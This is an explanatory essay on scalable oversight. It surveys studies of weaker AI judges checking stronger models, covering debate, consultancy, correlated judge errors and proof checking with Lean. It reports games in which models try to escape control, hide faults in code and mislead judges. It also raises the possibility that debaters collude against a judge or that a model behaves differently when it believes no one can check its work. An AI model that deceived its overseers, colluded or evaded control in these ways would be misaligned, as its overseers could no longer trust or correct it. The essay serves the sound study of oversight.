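People who read about 100 responses caught tricks that a strong model judge had missed. This safeguard works only while the readers can recognise a bad response. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In an encouraging early result, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better on difficult tasks than either they or the chatbot did alone.

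Language models may have to do much of this supervision, because there will be far more work than people can read. The case for letting a weaker judge oversee a stronger model rests on three premises:

- Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
- The judge's mistakes differ from those of the model it oversees.
- A judge that succeeds on cases people can check will also succeed on cases they can't.

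### Is checking easier than producing?

On some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 2,021 takes a fair number of trial divisions, but confirming that they are 43 and 47 takes one multiplication. A long argument in prose has no such shortcut, since a reader can miss a single false step among hundreds of true ones. OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and noted that the correctness of the attempts was hard to establish without expert review.

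Language models sometimes do worse at checking than at answering. GPT-4 correctly calculated the price of ten books when asked directly, but approved a wrong total when acting as a judge. So a useful test of oversight is whether a judge is more accurate when a stronger model argues for an answer than when the judge answers alone.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this test at Google DeepMind. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The researchers compared three procedures:

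- Answering alone: the judge sees only the question and the two answers.
- Consultancy: one model argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned to it, which is the wrong one half the time. The judge can question it over three rounds.
- Debate: two copies of the model argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge then decides.

On three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. On the other six, the debaters and the judge had the same information, so any advantage the debaters had came from ability.

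| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the article | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Text only, same information | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for the weakest and strongest judges |
| With images, same information | Better | No clear difference |

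Debate beat consultancy in every comparison, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%. Debate reliably beat a harder baseline, the judge answering alone, only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Even then, judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they saw a debate about it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They gained little or nothing from debate when they had the same information as the debaters.

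Most changes to the procedure made little difference, including cutting the debate to one round. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no clear effect or made the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

### When the stronger model chooses its own answer

In practice, a model would choose which answer to defend instead of being assigned a wrong one, and the judge would have to notice when its choice was wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined cases in which the model defended its own choice. On text-only questions where the judge had the same information as the model, that choice was right 84% of the time.

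In consultancy, the judges agreed with the model about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where a second copy argued against the choice, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as an invented example with 100 questions shows:

| | Right answers approved, of 84 | Wrong answers approved, of 16 | Judge's accuracy |
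|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 76 | 14 | 78% |
| Debate | 70 | 8 | 78% |

If the verdicts were used as training rewards, consultancy would reinforce almost twice as many wrong answers as debate would. This is the best argument for debate in the experiment, although its strength depends on how harmful it is to reject a good answer.

Stronger debaters also made the judges slightly more accurate, and debaters generally found it easier to argue for the truth. But developers had trained all of these models to be honest, which may have handicapped the debaters on the wrong side. Nobody had trained them to win debates. A model trained to win might learn to build an argument so long that its opponent couldn't find the flaw, or two debaters might learn to cooperate against the judge.

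### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a judge's chances depend on how much stronger the other model is. They set up four games between a "guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. Each model received a rating as a guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess:

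probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. The lines they fitted give an estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points more capable:

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
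|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for debate is not meaningfully better than the results for the other games, because a judge picking between two answers at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a player making random moves almost never wins the other games.

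The fitted trends are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This pattern held on three of four question sets, and the trend was flat on the fourth. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from extra ability than guards did, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. The 10.0% estimate for this game comes from extending straight lines on the assumption that they never level off. It is hard to reconcile with the games actually played, in which even the strongest attackers beat the weakest guards only about half the time.

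One proposed answer to a large gap is to close it in steps: a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, the final model is 500 points more capable than the first guard and 300 points better at the game. The formula gives:

| Steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
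|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Smaller steps are each easier to oversee, but using more of them creates more chances for failure. When a game favours the guard, a chain can help far more, raising the chance of success from about 5% to 95% in some of the modelled cases. When the game favours the Houdini, a single step is best. These results assume that a model that passes one step is completely trustworthy at the next, and that failures at different steps are independent. The Houdinis were also ordinary models prompted to deceive, and the games were simple.

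### Do judges make different mistakes from the models they judge?

A judge can correct a stronger model if it knows something the model doesn't, but it is much less useful if both believe the same false things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa.

Chance agreement here is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both choose the right option 64% of the time and the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option,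 so it also reflects how confident the models are.

Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models tend to agree with accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Using a judge that didn't write the response therefore doesn't solve the problem of self-preference.

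In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen was right on 41% of questions and Llama on 51%. If their written answers were right equally often, then out of every 100 answers from each model, the judge accepted at least 30 of the small Qwen's 59 wrong ones and at least 16 of Llama's 49. This is discouraging for the idea that checking is easier than answering, since the judge was ten times the size of the small Qwen and still missed many of its mistakes.

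Goel and colleagues also looked at a kind of oversight in which a small model labels data and a larger one learns from the labels. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

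The larger model ended up better than its supervisor, and it gained most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. This is evidence that weak supervision can work. But the small supervisor had already trained on these tasks and was more accurate than the larger model at the start, so it was weaker only in size. A judge doesn't have this advantage when the model it oversees is better at the task.

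The most worrying result is that, among 130 openly available models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern. The models date from early 2025 or before and answered multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models writing long responses.

Fewer mistakes can get past a judge even as its own mistakes become more similar to the model's. Suppose that a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have got the question wrong itself. If the model and judge are each wrong on 40% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 23% of questions. If they improve until each is wrong on only 5%, and the correlation rises to 0.7, both are wrong on less than 4%. Far fewer errors get past the judge, but it misses more than 70%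 of the model's errors, up from 58%. A developer would see high accuracy and few rejections, and most of the remaining errors would be ones the judge misses. Adding more judges would help little, because their errors would be correlated too.

### How many human labels a weaker judge can save

Correcting the bias in a judge's average score still requires human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

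The simplest case, with verdicts that either accept or reject a response, shows where the limit comes from. A pass rate estimated from n human labels alone has a variance of V/n, where V depends on the pass rate. If the judge's verdicts on other responses are free and unlimited, the best possible correction reduces this to

(1 − ρ²) × V/n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, people need to label 75% as many responses for the same precision.

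Now take a model that is right on 90 of 100 responses and a judge whose verdicts are also right on 90. The judge makes ten mistakes. If it catches six of the ten wrong responses, it has used up four mistakes by missing the others, which leaves six for rejecting good responses. Whatever number it catches, it rejects the same number of good responses by mistake. This table shows how many labels people would need instead of 1,000:

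| Wrong responses caught, of 10 | Good responses rejected, of 90 | Judge's accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 964 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 802 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 556 |
| 9 | 2 | 97% | 292 |

The first three judges are equally accurate, yet one saves almost nothing and another almost half. If a share w of the model's responses are wrong, the best that a judge of equal accuracy can do is

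ρ² = (1 − 2w) / (2 × (1 − w))

As the model approaches perfection, this approaches one half but never reaches it, so people always need more than half the labels. The limit doesn't apply to a judge more accurate than the model, as the last row shows.

The derivation assumes that people label a random sample of responses and that their labels are correct. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, because a judge that was always wrong would be as informative as a perfect one, since a developer could reverse its verdicts. The derivation concerns only the pass rate of one model, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for finding individual mistakes. Finding a real error in a proof is valuable whatever the judge's average accuracy.

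Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their own tests than the theoretical limit allows. This is a serious restriction for leading models, because a model better than every existing one has no judge more accurate than itself, unless the judge can use something other than its own reading.

### Does success carry over to cases nobody can check?

The premise that judges can oversee models stronger than themselves is the hardest to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that someone has to know the right verdicts to confirm that an oversight method works, but people need the method for tasks where they struggle to reach those verdicts themselves. Researchers get around this by using tasks that experts can check and testing whether a weaker judge can match the experts. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used questions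 with known answers. A good result shows that a judge can oversee a stronger model, but only on tasks where somebody stronger than the judge could supply the answers.

Even when answers can be checked, a judge that works well on one model's answers may not work well on another's. Badshah and colleagues' small judge could settle far fewer answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one, and GPT-4o-mini became a less reliable judge as the model it was rewarding changed. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say developers should separately test whether a trained judge still works on responses from future models and on questions it hasn't seen.

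Statistical guarantees don't remove the difficulty of overseeing a stronger model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making an agent cautious with a technique for setting thresholds that keep the failure rate below a limit. Such guarantees normally require the cases used to set the threshold to resemble later ones, and that resemblance is in doubt when the model is stronger than its judge. A model whose good behaviour depends on cues that a grader will reward it could also behave differently when the cues indicate that nobody can check its work.

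### When the experts' answers are wrong

A further problem is that the experts who supply the reference answers also make mistakes, as evidence from theoretical physics shows. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. One example is calculating the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. A specialist could typically solve one of these problems in about a day or less.

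Physicists normally write such an answer as a formula, which can take many equivalent forms. The researchers put specific values into the questions, including some for quantities that don't matter, so that each answer became a number that is hard to guess. A program can then compare that number with the reference without a judge. They also considered having a judge rewrite each formula in a standard notation so that an algebra program could compare it with the reference, but decided that this would add another source of error.

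OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reference on 49 of the 50 problems. It had at first seemed to fail several more, but when the researchers reviewed these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Two other questions didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted more than one answer to each.

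If four of 50 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 92%, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts gets credit for them. Using such references in training would teach a model those mistakes. In Lin's examination study, giving judges the correct official answer made them most consistent, but a judge that follows a wrong reference will consistently reject correct work.

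The experts found these errors because Astra disagreed with them. If it had made the same mistake as an expert, nobody would have had reason to look. Disagreement between a strong model and a reference answer is a good reason to recheck both, but agreement doesn't establish that either is right. Physics benchmarks may have many more such errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded answers to leading physics benchmarks and found that the evaluations themselves were broken.

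Better models' mistakes also took more expertise to spot. Some of the weaker models in TheoPhysEval used formulas for five-dimensional space in a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors, such as taking its starting data from a relevant paper when the question specified different data.

### How a proof checker lets the weaker party check the stronger

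A proof checker can verify proofs written by a model far more capable than itself. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, how persuasive the writing is, or the order in which proofs are presented.

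In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the model finished the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both. Hardly anyone could have found this proof, and few people could check the written version with confidence, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the Lean version.

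Running the checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone must still confirm that it matches what the mathematicians meant. Suppose a person wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement is true, the proof takes one line, and Lean accepts it. The checker worked correctly, as did the program that counted the numbers in "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

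Comparing a statement with its intended meaning still requires reading, but far less of it. For an earlier set of ten OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists the twelve main theorems, where to find each one and which axioms it uses. A reader checking the translation has to examine twelve statements and the definitions behind them, rather than 249 pages of proof. An error in the definition of "prime", for example, would be as harmful as a wrong theorem. A judge can help by translating the formal statements back into ordinary language, but it may overlook a missing condition, as it may in any other text.

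Readers also have to notice how much of a paper the formal theorem covers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers reporting exceptions to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says roughly that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has its standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the accepted theorem doesn't cover that claim.

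Many results have no formal version. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research of this kind. Checking the results without a Lean proof still depends on expert readers or on model judges that also work by reading.

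A certificate also doesn't explain anything. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one written proof covered routine preparation at length and then introduced its central idea deep in the text without comment, and that the Lean version didn't help readers understand it either. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the local smoothing proof and the two other results it announced the same day. The lack of explanation matters less for oversight than for mathematics, because a person can safely rely on a theorem without understanding its proof.

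### What an outside check can settle

Few tasks are as suitable for outside checks as mathematics. The table sorts tasks by how much something other than the judge's own reading can establish:

| Task | What an outside check can establish | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Program | It gives the right output on the tested inputs | Whether the tests cover what matters, and whether it has side effects |
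| Calculation | The result matches an independent one | Whether the reference is right and the method valid |
| Factual claim | A source supports it | Whether the source is right, and what the answer leaves out |
| Judgment of value or long-term effect | Very little when the decision is due | Almost everything |

Suppose a town asks a model whether to build a flood wall. A program can add up the costs, a judge with a search tool can check the report's figure for how high the river rose in 1953, and engineers can test the flood simulation on past storms. None of these checks shows whether the wall is worth more to the town than a new school, or whether it will encourage people to build houses in places that will flood in fifty years. A stronger model may well have better answers to these questions, but a weaker judge can only compare those answers with what it already believes.

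*PHYRD* (2026) points out that a model's argument can be invalid even if its program runs or its result agrees numerically. The benchmark, which has 106 problems in theoretical physics, therefore assesses derivations as well as results. The failures it reports include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and faulty algebra. Such failures matter when people want to reuse the method on a problem whose answer they don't know.

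Judgments of value and long-term effect currently depend on people, but human evaluation has limits too. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on decisions that European executives face and found that the models fell short of experts. It describes human evaluation as the best method for such open-ended tasks, but acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. The study also tried one leading language model as the judge and found the same biases that earlier studies had described.

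Waiting for the outcome can be a better, though slow, check on some of these decisions. A forecast about next month can soon be checked, and a judge's record on many such forecasts helps show how reliable the judge is. But the effects of a flood wall take decades to appear, by which time the town will have acted on the advice, and nobody will see what would have happened without the wall.
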